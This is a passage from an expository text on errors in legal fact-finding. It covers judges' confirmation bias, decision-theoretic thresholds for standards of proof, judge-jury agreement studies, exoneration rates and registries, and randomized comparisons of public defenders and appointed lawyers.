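The closest experimental test of written reasons used a more demanding exercise, in which judges list reasons for and against a conclusion. Zenker (2016) and his colleagues developed it as a remedy for legal bias, and later tried it on 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Swedish courts, who had to decide how far a witness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Both groups showed little bias to begin with, and the exercise produced a small improvement among the professionals only. This is weak support for the ordinary duty to give reasons, which judges usually fulfil after reaching a verdict and which does not require them to make the best case against it.

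Full appeals on the facts have a mixed record in the known miscarriages of justice. An appeal corrected the Outreau convictions, but by then the main accuser had admitted lying, and the prosecutor asked for acquittals. In the Schiedam case, the appeal court convicted again. Rupp's wife could not appeal on the facts, because German law allows an appeal only on points of law against a regional court's verdict in a serious case. Lidén and her colleagues have also looked for confirmation bias in Swedish appeals, but it is hard to tell from court records whether a refusal to overturn a conviction was biased or correct. An appeal that starts from the same file is also less independent than it looks, because the file still contains whatever misled the first court.

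Investigators in both France and the Netherlands already had a duty to look for evidence of innocence, and it did not prevent either error. In experiments on partisan investigators, a general instruction to be objective has done little. More specific instructions may help. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, people who named a suspect early while reading a police file went on to favour evidence against him. Asking them to say why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to think of other suspects did not. Schmittat and Englich (2016) found that responsibility reduced confirmation bias among legal experts. This is some evidence for the continental idea that whoever judges should also take responsibility for the inquiry, and against the view that a passive judge is always safer.

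Panels and lay judges offer another check. A panel makes fewer errors than a single judge largely because its members' mistakes differ, and that advantage shrinks if they have all read the same one-sided file. Lay judges who have not read it could offer a view that it hasn't shaped. But they have to deliberate with a presiding judge who knows the case far better, and Engel cites an experiment in which lay judges' lack of pre-trial information put them at a disadvantage.

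## Standards of proof and the distribution of error

Even a judge who has read no file and heard two capable lawyers will sometimes finish a trial unsure what happened. She has to decide anyway, and the law sets how sure she must be before she decides against the defendant. This threshold, the standard of proof, mainly affects which kind of mistake she makes more often, and does not help her see the facts more clearly.

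### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

The American law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory to this problem in 1968. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of a false conviction and C2 the cost of a false acquittal. If the court convicts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it acquits, the expected cost is p × C2. Convicting costs less when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

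p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a false conviction and a false acquittal are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is a 0.5 probability of guilt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a ratio that Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) discuss in their study of reasonable doubt. If he meant that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

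The optimal threshold of proof depends only on the ratio of the harm of a false conviction to the harm of a false acquittal. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this to criticise the usual explanation for the strict criminal standard, which is that a criminal defendant has so much to lose. High stakes also make it worse to acquit a murderer, and multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change the threshold. A defender of the strict standard has to argue that false convictions are worse than false acquittals, not only that they are bad.

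The simple rule also assigns no value to correct verdicts. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) gives a fuller version, which compares each mistake with the correct verdict it replaces. Suppose a false conviction is a loss of 10, a false acquittal is a loss of 1, and convicting a guilty person is a gain of 1. Acquitting a guilty person is then 2 worse than convicting him, and the threshold for conviction falls to 10/12, or 0.83.

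### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and the court can sum up the evidence in each case as a single score. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for innocent defendants and 2 for guilty ones. A defendant who scores 1 is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. At a score of x, the odds of guilt are e^(2x − 2) to one, so a defendant needs a score of about 2.15 to reach odds of ten to one, or a probability of 0.91.

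The table shows what happens at each threshold, and then what happens if better evidence moves the two averages 3 apart.

| Distance between the averages | Threshold | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 159 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.6% | 56.0% | 288 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.2% | 23.2% | 122 |

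Raising the threshold for conviction cuts false convictions to a tenth of their former number, but the court then acquits more than half of the guilty and makes nearly twice as many mistakes overall. Anyone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal should still prefer the higher threshold. Better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake without changing the threshold. The distance between the average strength of the evidence against guilty and innocent defendants measures how well the court can tell them apart. That ability depends on how the court gathers and weighs evidence, while the threshold is a choice about values.

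Kaplow's view is roughly that accuracy sets the overall error rate and the burden of proof determines how the errors are divided. In the example, though, the threshold also changes the overall rate.

Researchers need both error rates to tell a change in the standard of proof from a change in how well a court separates the guilty from the innocent. If the strength of evidence against each group is normally distributed with the same spread, a researcher could convert each error rate into a distance from the threshold in standard deviations and add the two to get the distance between the groups' averages. That distance is about 2 for a court that convicts 84 per cent of the guilty and 16 per cent of the innocent, and also for one that convicts 44 per cent of the guilty and 1.6 per cent of the innocent. A change in the number of convictions alone, like the one Thibaut, Walker and Lind found when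 they gave biased judges two presenters, could come from either source.

Blackstone's ratio also gives a different threshold if it describes numbers of people rather than how bad each error is. At 0.91, with the averages 2 apart, the court acquits about 36 guilty defendants for every innocent one it convicts. To acquit ten, it would need a threshold of about 0.82. The ratio also depends on the share of defendants who are guilty. If 80 per cent were guilty and the court took this into account, a threshold of 0.91 would produce about 16 false acquittals for each false conviction. Kaplow shows that ratios of this kind can mislead badly, because a legal system could improve its ratio of correct to incorrect outcomes just by prosecuting more innocent people, as long as it acquitted enough of them.

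### Who loses when the proof falls short

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the threshold. American lawyers distinguish the burden of producing enough evidence for the case to go ahead from the burden of persuading the fact-finder at the end. In a civil case with a threshold of 0.5, the burden of persuasion decides only exact ties. With a threshold of 0.91 it matters far more, because the side that bears it can lose even when it is probably right.

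In the tavern killing, suppose the jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the man with the knife acted in self-defence. If the prosecution has to disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, they should acquit. If the defendant has to prove that self-defence is more likely than not, they should convict on the same evidence. The US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to put this burden on the defendant in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), although most states put it on the prosecution and Ohio has since done the same.

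Under a presumption, a court accepts a fact unless someone casts enough doubt on it. *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction* (Engel 2008) describes how courts use presumptions to help plaintiffs without lowering the general standard of proof. The plaintiff proves the conditions of a familiar pattern, such as that the defendant drove into the back of her car. The defendant then has to show why this case might be different. Courts can also shift the burden of proof entirely, or relax the standard for facts that are hard to prove, such as the exact amount of a loss.

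The presumption of innocence is harder to express as a number. *Enhancing and Restraining Accuracy in Adjudication* (Saks, 1988) compares legal presumptions to the null hypothesis in science, the assumption of no effect that a researcher tries to reject. It compares the standard of proof to the level of statistical significance. The comparison is loose because a significance level limits the share of innocent people who are convicted, while a standard of proof sets how probable a defendant's guilt must be. In the example with averages 2 apart, a court that convicted everyone scoring above 1.64 would convict 5 per cent of the innocent, but a defendant who just reached that score would be only 78 per cent likely to be guilty.

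The philosopher Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, notes that American juries convict roughly 80 per cent of the people who go to trial, so most defendants are guilty. He accepts instructing jurors to ignore this and to acknowledge that they have not yet seen any proof. Such an instruction would protect defendants, because in the example a juror who began by thinking the defendant 80 per cent likely to be guilty would need a score of only 1.46 to reach a probability of 0.91, and would convict 7.2 per cent of innocent defendants instead of 1.6 per cent.

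### Three American standards and one continental standard

American trials use three main standards of proof. Most civil plaintiffs need only a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that their claim is more likely true than not. Pennsylvania tells jurors to imagine a pair of scales and find for the plaintiff if they tip even slightly in her favor. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a stricter standard for decisions such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Criminal convictions require proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*, which the Supreme Court made a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970).

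Courts have struggled to define reasonable doubt, and Pi and colleagues discuss courts that refuse to define it. Pennsylvania's guidance compares reaching the required certainty to a room reaching 75 degrees, which people can sense although nobody can point to the 75th degree.

Continental law generally uses a single standard in civil and criminal cases, the judge's *inner conviction* that the facts are true. Under the French criminal code, judges and jurors need only decide whether they are personally convinced. In 1970, Germany's highest civil court ruled on the case of a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, the youngest daughter of the last Russian tsar. It held that a judge must be sure enough for practical purposes to put doubts to rest, but does not have to rule out every possible doubt. Schweizer reports that German and Swiss scholars who put a number on the required certainty usually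 choose one above 90 per cent.

Because continental courts use such a strict standard in civil cases, the American law professors Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin wondered in a 2002 article "how civilians can be so wrong". By civilians they meant lawyers in the continental tradition. If wrongly making a defendant pay and wrongly denying a plaintiff payment are equally bad, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the harm from mistakes. In the example, a threshold of 0.91 would produce 288 wrong judgments per 1,000 cases instead of 159, almost all of them against plaintiffs who deserved to win. Clermont and Sherwin suspected that continental law cared more about how legitimate its courts appeared than about deciding rationally. In *Standards of Proof in Japan and the United States*, Clermont finds that Japan also requires civil plaintiffs to prove their case to nearly the criminal standard.

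The Italian jurist Michele Taruffo replied that they had taken scattered remarks by a few, mostly French, scholars out of context and had not checked what continental courts actually do. Engel sees a deeper disagreement, in which American civil law treats proof as objective and measurable against a scale, while continental law treats it as a state of the judge's mind.

The economic case for the American rule is also less simple than Clermont and Sherwin suggested. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* uses a formal model to argue that, given the rules of evidence, the common-law standard may give people the strongest incentive to behave well without minimising errors. A system that puts more weight on avoiding errors would look more like the continental one.

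### How judges and jurors apply the standards

Schweizer tested Taruffo's point about practice on judges and judicial clerks in Berne and Zurich, and got different thresholds from different questions. He asked 160 of them how sure they had to be before finding for a civil plaintiff, and the median answer was 91 per cent. He then asked 47 people at a court seminar to divide 100,000 francs among efforts to prevent each possible outcome of a loan dispute. Most allocated as much to preventing a wrongful order to pay as to preventing a wrongful refusal, which implies a threshold of 51 per cent.

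For the third measure, the 160 judges and clerks decided a case about an undocumented loan of 20,000 francs and said how strongly they believed the lender. Schweizer gave the same case to members of the German public. For both groups together, the chance of finding for the lender passed 50 per cent when belief reached 63 per cent. The judges and clerks were no stricter than the public. On average they were 76 per cent convinced of the lender's story, well below the 91 per cent they said they needed, yet 71 per cent of them ordered the borrower to pay.

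In the experiment, the outcome also depended heavily on who brought the case. When the lender sued, 29 per cent of court members found for the borrower. When the borrower sued for a declaration that he owed nothing, only 4 per cent did, on the same evidence. The participants read a short summary and heard no witnesses, but the results give Taruffo's objection some support. Continental judges may state a much higher civil standard than they apply.

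American judges give fairly consistent percentages for the legal standards they apply. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges who expressed these standards as percentages at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It compares their answers with C.M.A. McCauliff's 1982 survey of federal judges and with *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's 1971 study of judges, jurors and students.

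| Group | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, 1971 | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors, 1971 | 79% | 73% |
| Students, 1971 | 89% | 73% |
| Federal judges, 1982 | 90% | 56% |
| Judges, 2007–2012 | 90% | 54% |

The judges in the latest survey put clear and convincing evidence at 73 per cent and reasonable doubt at an average of 90, close to the threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies. The 69 jurors surveyed in 1971 barely distinguished the criminal standard from the civil one. If they applied their own estimates, they would convict too easily in criminal cases and require too much proof from civil plaintiffs. In a later study, 480 adults eligible for jury service put reasonable doubt at only 61 per cent.

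When surveys ask judges what threshold of proof they apply, the judges know what answer the law expects. Schweizer points out that when researchers instead infer the threshold from how bad people say each kind of mistake would be, it often barely exceeds 50 per cent, even in criminal cases.

Verdicts offer a better test of whether the standard matters. In *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013), participants judged the same evidence under American instructions for either preponderance or reasonable doubt. The stricter instruction lowered the conviction rate, as the law intends. It might not have, because people who build a coherent story tend to play down whatever contradicts it, and they could have met a stricter standard by playing it down more. In early results that Engel reported in 2008, the stricter instruction instead made it easier for participants to acquit while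 still taking the incriminating evidence seriously. They seem to have acquitted because the proof fell short, without persuading themselves that the defendant was innocent.

But Glöckner and Engel also changed the stated probabilities of individual pieces of evidence, sometimes by a lot, while keeping the rest of the case the same. This affected neither the conviction rate nor the participants' estimates of the probability of conviction. Raising the standard of proof would not correct this failure to distinguish stronger evidence from weaker. If a juror treats a witness who is 80 per cent reliable like one who is 99 per cent reliable, a stricter standard will make her acquit more often in both cases without helping her tell them apart.

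Rewording the instruction has had mixed effects. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found in 1985 that different legal definitions of the standards made no difference to students' verdicts, but that students acquitted more often when told to require a higher probability (51, 71 or 91 per cent). In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, Norbert Kerr and his colleagues defined a reasonable doubt as almost any doubt, defined it as a substantial doubt, or left it undefined. Students told that almost any doubt was reasonable convicted least often. Dhami and Lundrigan, in *Effects of judicial instructions and juror characteristics*, found that telling people to be "sure" of guilt made their interpretations more alike, and that "firmly convinced" helped them understand the standard. Neither wording made them more confident in applying it.

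### Whether the criminal threshold is too high

Laudan argues that reasonable doubt is not a real standard of proof, because it depends on how confident the jurors feel when it should depend on how well the evidence supports guilt. He also argues that it is so demanding that it frees many guilty people. Diego Dei Vecchi disputes both claims in *Laudan's Error* (2020). The strongest versions of the two claims are hard to reconcile, because a phrase that sets no definite level of proof cannot reliably set one that is too high. Laudan could reply that jurors do settle on some level, and that it is too high in practice.

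The decision rule shows how his second objection would change the threshold for conviction. A violent offender who goes free may attack someone else, which makes a false acquittal worse. If counting this harm makes a false conviction three times as bad as a false acquittal, rather than ten times, the threshold falls to 0.75. In the example with averages 2 apart, the court would then convict 117 more guilty people and 22 more innocent people per 1,000 defendants. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how many crimes the 117 would have gone on to commit, which varies greatly between kinds of offender.

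Changing the jury's instructions would directly affect only a small share of the people who go free. Laudan (2015), in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent, the Frequency of False Acquittals*, reports that of 232,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008 but not convicted, only about 15,000 had gone to trial. A lower standard could have a wider effect if prosecutors pursued cases they now drop, and if more defendants, including some innocent ones, pleaded guilty.

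In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law*, Laudan quotes an 1876 writer who argued that if the mere chance of convicting an innocent person were intolerable, the courts would have to close, because that mistake might happen at the next trial.

Kaplow argues that the decision rule is the wrong starting point because it takes the defendant's conduct as given and is based on how likely he is to be guilty. He instead examines how the threshold changes what people do before anyone goes to court. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, because offenders are more likely to be punished. It also discourages some harmless or useful acts, such as a doctor treating a high-risk patient, because innocent people fear a mistaken judgment. The best threshold balances these two effects. It can be well below 0.5 if the harm is grave and easy to deter and few useful activities are at risk, or very high if the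 reverse is true.

On this view, a higher threshold could even increase the number of false convictions, because weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, more investigations and so more innocent suspects. Suppose 1,000 investigations lead to 20 false convictions. If a stricter standard reduces an innocent suspect's risk of conviction by a quarter but the number of crimes rises by half, there will be 22 or 23 false convictions. Kaplow calls this plausible without showing that it happens. The example with averages 2 apart suggests that it would take a large response from criminals. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91 reduced the risk to innocent defendants to a tenth, so prosecutions would have to increase tenfold to cancel the gain.

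Kaplow concedes that the figures needed to calculate the best threshold are not readily available. A judge in a particular case could not estimate how her standard affects crime, though a legislature might make a rough estimate for a whole class of offences.

A high standard of proof also protects defendants less than it seems to if the defence cannot find evidence. Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* that safeguards such as the burden of persuasion work only if defendants have access to information. For example, a jury that never hears that the dead man threatened the defendant may have no reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt.

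### Objections to putting a number on proof

The disagreement over numbers reached an American appeals court in 2004. Three young men had robbed a woman at night in Washington, and months later she identified one of the accused at his trial. She rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence against him. The court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because of Simon and Mahan's survey, in which no judge seemed willing to convict at 70 per cent and few, if any, at 80. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He had some reason for caution, because witnesses who say they are 80 per cent sure may be right much more or much less often than that.

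Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, also doubted that numbers would help juries. He thought probabilities were useful for investment, gambling and science, but that telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts was very different from telling them to decide whether guilt is more than 95 per cent likely. Kagehiro and Stanton's results are some evidence against his view, since their participants responded to numbers and not to words. But the results do not show that participants estimated the probability of guilt accurately, and a precise threshold is of little use if they did not.

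Treating the standard of proof as a probability also creates a problem when a claim has several parts. If a plaintiff must prove that she lent the money and that the loan is overdue, and the two facts are independent and each 60 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is 36 per cent. A court that applies the civil standard to each fact separately will still find for her. Some scholars want to raise the standard for each part, to about 71 per cent with two independent facts, so that the whole claim is more likely true than not. Clermont (2019), in *Staying Faithful to the Standards of Proof*, opposes such reforms and thinks academics have misunderstood what the standards require. Jurors who decide by comparing whole stories, as Pennington and Hastie found, may partly avoid the problem because they never split the claim.

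Ross (2024) discusses a harder problem, the "Proof Paradox", in an introduction to the philosophy of legal proof. In a well-known version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and one refuses, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.91, so the decision rule seems to recommend convicting all 100. Yet most people would not convict any of them on this evidence alone.

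Kaplow's reasoning suggests one reason to hesitate before convicting everyone who was in the yard. A prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of the attack, so the punishment would not deter anyone from joining it. The man who refused would also have no way to defend himself, because the evidence against him would be the same whatever he had done. An eyewitness may be wrong more often than one time in a hundred, but her report depends on what the defendant did, and his lawyer can question her about it.

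## Court records on verdict errors and the influence of counsel

A trial record gives the charge, the evidence and the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the verdict was correct. Researchers therefore use three indirect methods to estimate how often verdicts are wrong. They compare the verdicts two fact-finders would give in the same case, count the convictions that courts later overturn, and compare the outcomes of similar defendants who happened to get different lawyers. Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States.

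### When judge and jury see the same trial

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had tried in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison on some 300 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington. The judges in the later study wrote down their own verdict before the jury announced its decision. The table splits hung juries evenly between convictions and acquittals.

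| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the earlier cases and 75 per cent of the later ones. When they disagreed, the judge would usually have convicted.

Eisenberg and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to juries requiring stronger proof. Judges and jurors had each rated the prosecution's evidence on a seven-point scale. In cases that judges rated 4, the judges would have convicted about 65 per cent of defendants, while juries convicted about half. The pattern in middling cases was the same whether the researchers used the judges' ratings or the jurors'. Surveys suggest instead that jurors require less proof, since those Simon and Mahan questioned in 1971 set a lower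 figure for reasonable doubt than judges did. As with Schweizer's Swiss judges, people may apply a different standard of proof from the one they state.

Some disagreements may not be about the facts. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law, an idea that Farrell and Givelber (2010) re-examined in *Liberation Reconsidered*. A jury that acquits a man out of sympathy may still have judched correctly what he did.

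Agreement also varied by location, from 64 per cent in Washington and 66 per cent in the Bronx to 88 per cent in Los Angeles and 89 per cent in the Phoenix area. The lower figure in the Bronx doesn't show that its juries were worse, because lawyers who believe that local juries acquit readily will settle different cases by plea, and the cases left for trial may be harder. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and a judge might be more cautious if her verdict sent someone to prison.

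### From agreement to accuracy

MacCoun's warning applies here because a disagreement between judge and jury shows that one of them was wrong, but not which one. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, the statistician Spencer (2006) used such disagreements to estimate how accurate verdicts are.

If judge and jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Excluding hung juries, they agreed in 77 per cent of the later cases, which gives a p of about 0.87. In 1,000 such trials, both would be right in 757, both wrong in 17, and they would disagree in 226. The equation has a second solution, 0.13, which we can reject only by assuming that courts do better than chance.

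For the 1950s trials the same calculation gives 89 per cent. Spencer considers these figures optimistic. If judges are more accurate than juries, the figure for juries must be lower. More importantly, judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so the same evidence can mislead both and they can agree on a wrong verdict. If convincing but mistaken witnesses lead both to the wrong verdict in 100 of the 1,000 trials, agreement of 77 per cent implies that each is right only about 76 per cent of the time.

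The 77 per cent agreement rate is also only 15 points higher than chance, since a judge and jury who ignored the evidence but convicted as often as these did would agree 62 per cent of the time.

Spencer then used the ratings of the evidence to estimate the two kinds of error separately. One version of his model gives these rates.

| Error | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Not-guilty defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
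| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |

An estimated 28 per cent of the defendants were not guilty. Out of 100 trials, juries would wrongly convict about 7 of these 28 defendants, or 25 per cent, and wrongly acquit about 10 of the 72 guilty ones. One jury conviction in ten would therefore be a mistake. The ratio of false acquittals to false convictions is far below Blackstone's ten to one. These estimates are rough, and the standard error on the 25 per cent is 7 percentage points.

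Judges and juries in the table differ mostly in their threshold for conviction. If we convert the error rates into distances as before, the evidence separates guilty from not-guilty defendants by about 1.8 standard deviations for juries and 2.4 for judges. With the other version of Spencer's model that fits the data, the figures are 2.0 and 2.2. Judges may be slightly better at telling guilty from not-guilty defendants, but there is too little data to be sure.

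Spencer also cautions that "not guilty" in his model may not mean innocent. If judge and jury both acquit a guilty man because the evidence is weak, the model will probably class him as not guilty. The model also does not account for strong but misleading evidence, so it will tend to class an innocent man as guilty if both would convict him.

### What exonerations reveal

Exonerations, in which an official decision clears someone after conviction, can reveal false convictions, but a raw count is a poor measure of how common they are. In 2006 the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. He divided the known exonerations, almost all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including burglaries and drug cases that nobody had re-examined.

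Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, chose to study condemned prisoners because they nearly always have lawyers and courts review their cases repeatedly. Death sentences make up less than a tenth of one per cent of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12 per cent of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

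Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6 per cent) were exonerated through proceedings begun by the end of 2004. That figure understates the error rate for two reasons. Many prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, whereas an exoneration took ten years on average. More than a third had left death row, mostly for life imprisonment, where their chance of exoneration fell to about an eighth of what it had been because their lawyers and the courts had largely stopped looking for errors.

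Gross and colleagues corrected for both with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to account for patients who drop out of a study. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 condemned prisoners, courts exonerate 20 over ten years and then reduce the sentences of 500. In the next ten years, courts exonerate 10 of the 480 still on death row. The raw rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. But a prisoner who stayed on death row had a 2 per cent chance of exoneration in the first decade and, if not exonerated by then, a 2.1 per cent chance in the second, or about 4 per cent in all. The method assumes that the people who left would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed.

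Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if all of them remained under threat of execution. They treat this as a lower bound on false convictions, since some innocent people on death row never prove their innocence. The figure may also be too low if doubts about guilt help prisoners get shorter sentences, because the people who leave death row would then include more innocent ones. Any exonerations of guilty people would bias the estimate upward.

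Earlier estimates for narrower groups are similar. Gross and O'Brien found that 2.3 per cent of the people sentenced to death from 1973 to 1989 were exonerated by the end of 2004. Michael Risinger estimated an error rate of 3.3 per cent for murders that included rape, counting only errors that DNA could expose, but he based this on just eleven exonerations. None of these rates applies to burglary or drug cases. Murder investigations may go wrong more often, because the victim cannot testify and the police are under pressure to solve the case, or less often, because everyone works harder on them.

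The number of exonerations each year depends heavily on how many people are looking for them. The National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025) reported 147 for 2024, with an average of 13.5 years lost to imprisonment. Innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63 per cent of them, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* (2025). The registry's next report, which the forensic-science blogger HL (2026) reproduced, listed only 97 for 2025, the lowest initial count since 2013. The registry expects to find more, and the drop is not evidence that juries have improved, because most exonerations concern convictions from many years earlier.

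Exonerations also show only one kind of error. No organisation reinvestigates acquittals to find the guilty people among them.

### Why exonerations cannot rank countries

The American registry of exonerations held 3,797 cases by August 2026, the British one 507 and the Canadian one 93. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the European Registry of Exonerations, which had only 144 cases from 20 countries, including 33 from Germany, 18 from Italy and 15 from the Netherlands. Relative to population, the United States has more than ten times as many recorded exonerations as the Netherlands. These counts alone do not show that inquisitorial courts convict fewer innocent people.

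But the registries count different things. A Dutch defendant can have three new judges hear the whole case again on appeal, and if they acquit him, the European registry leaves him out because his conviction never became final. The six people acquitted on appeal in the Outreau case fall outside its definition for the same reason. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the law. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the first 200 Americans cleared by DNA, only 28 had won anything on appeal. An error that a Dutch appeal court might have caught can therefore be counted in the United States as an exoneration decades later.

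The chance of finding an error also differs between countries. Most European countries restrict access to court files, so the European registry relies on sources such as newspapers, published judgments and podcasts. A formal review body took part in only 12 of its 144 cases. In England and Wales, an official commission that can send convictions back to the appeal courts referred 260 of the 420 cases on record. Dutch courts can reopen a closed case only if there is new evidence. A Dutch project in which students reinvestigate doubtful convictions has examined about 60 cases since 2002. Courts reopened three of them and acquitted two people.

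Ninety-seven of the cases from England and Wales come from a single scandal, in which people who ran local post offices were prosecuted on the basis of faulty accounting software. One scandal can therefore distort a national total.

False confessions contributed to 35 per cent of the recorded European cases and 13 per cent of the American ones, while perjury or false accusation contributed to 33 per cent in Europe and 64 per cent in America. That would fit the idea that inquisitorial systems rely too heavily on the suspect's own words and adversarial systems on partisan witnesses. However, the founders of the European registry all specialise in false confessions, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more likely to hear of such cases.

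Even perfect registries of false convictions would not be enough to rank countries fairly. We would also need to know how many innocent people each country put on trial. And we would need to count false acquittals, because a country could avoid false convictions by convicting nobody.

### The same kind of case with a different lawyer

If a court always found the truth, it would not matter which lawyer a defendant had. Whether it does matter is hard to test, because rich clients choose famous lawyers and good lawyers can choose their cases. Philadelphia's way of assigning lawyers to poor murder defendants helps avoid this problem. Since April 1993, a clerk has sent every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, and the other four to private lawyers appointed by a judge.

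*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared public defenders with court-appointed private lawyers in 3,157 cases from 1994 to 2005. Public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 per cent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent. They did not change the number of charges on which courts found their clients guilty. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of programme reviews, reports no significant difference between the groups in the length of minimum or maximum sentences. The public defenders' advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in avoiding murder convictions and life sentences.

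Many defendants later changed lawyers. Only 59 per cent of those assigned to a public defender still had one at the next court stage, while 16 per cent of the other defendants had gained one. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would be misleading, because public defenders had to give up cases in which they had previously represented a witness, and those cases may have been more serious. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment and scaled up the result to account for the changes. If assignment lowered convictions by 4 percentage points and raised the share with a public defender by 44 points, having one would lower convictions by about 9 points.

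The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, as expected with assignment by rotation. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same cases with the methods of older studies, which lacked random assignment, the lawyer's effect looked much smaller.

Such a difference is evidence of error, for the same reason as in Spamann's experiment on students' predictions. For example, 200 defendants with appointed lawyers might receive 100 murder convictions, and 200 similar defendants with public defenders might receive 81. Because a clerk assigned the lawyers by rotation, the two groups should contain about the same number of murderers. If each contains 81, the first group includes at least 19 false convictions. If each contains 100, the second includes at least 19 false acquittals. Any number in between also gives at least 19 errors across the two groups, and there may be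 many more that neither kind of lawyer prevented.

The comparison doesn't show which group had the errors. Better lawyers may have saved innocent people or helped murderers escape conviction. Some of the difference may also come from what Damaska called legal evaluation, since a killing can be murder or a lesser crime depending on how a court judges the defendant's state of mind. Each jury may also have decided correctly on the evidence it heard, in which case the errors came from the search for evidence, which the defence lawyer controls.

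Interviews with Philadelphia judges and lawyers suggest why the search differed. Two salaried public defenders worked on each case, with investigators and a budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge to pay for experts, and depended on judges for future appointments. They were also paid less and worked in relative isolation. Demougin and Deffains raised the same problem about defendants who cannot afford a search, but here the state paid both kinds of lawyer.

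Studies of other courts have mostly also found that a defendant's lawyer affects the outcome. David Abrams and Albert Yoon (2007) studied a public defender's office in Las Vegas that assigned felony cases to its own lawyers at random. Clients of lawyers with ten years' experience spent 17 per cent less time in prison on average than clients of first-year lawyers. Yotam Shem-Tov compared co-defendants in San Francisco, where public defenders could represent only one person in each case. The public defenders' clients were about a fifth less likely to go to prison than co-defendants with appointed private lawyers.

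Pay seems to influence how hard lawyers work as well as which lawyer a defendant gets. Amanda Agan, Matthew Freedman and Emily Owens (2021) found that in one large Texas county the same lawyers got worse results for defendants whom the court assigned to them than for clients who hired them. Differences between the cases explain part of the gap. The rest fits Dewatripont and Tirole's view that advocates search for evidence when they have a financial incentive to do so.

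Lawyers can also affect outcomes in ways that aren't evidence of factual error. In 2019, Anderson, Heaton and Maya Buenaventura reported on a Bronx defence office where lawyers work in teams with social workers and other specialists. Compared with a conventional public defender, the office cut expected sentences by 24 per cent but left conviction rates unchanged. Judges may reasonably give a shorter sentence to someone who has found treatment or a job.

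### Evidence that nobody opens

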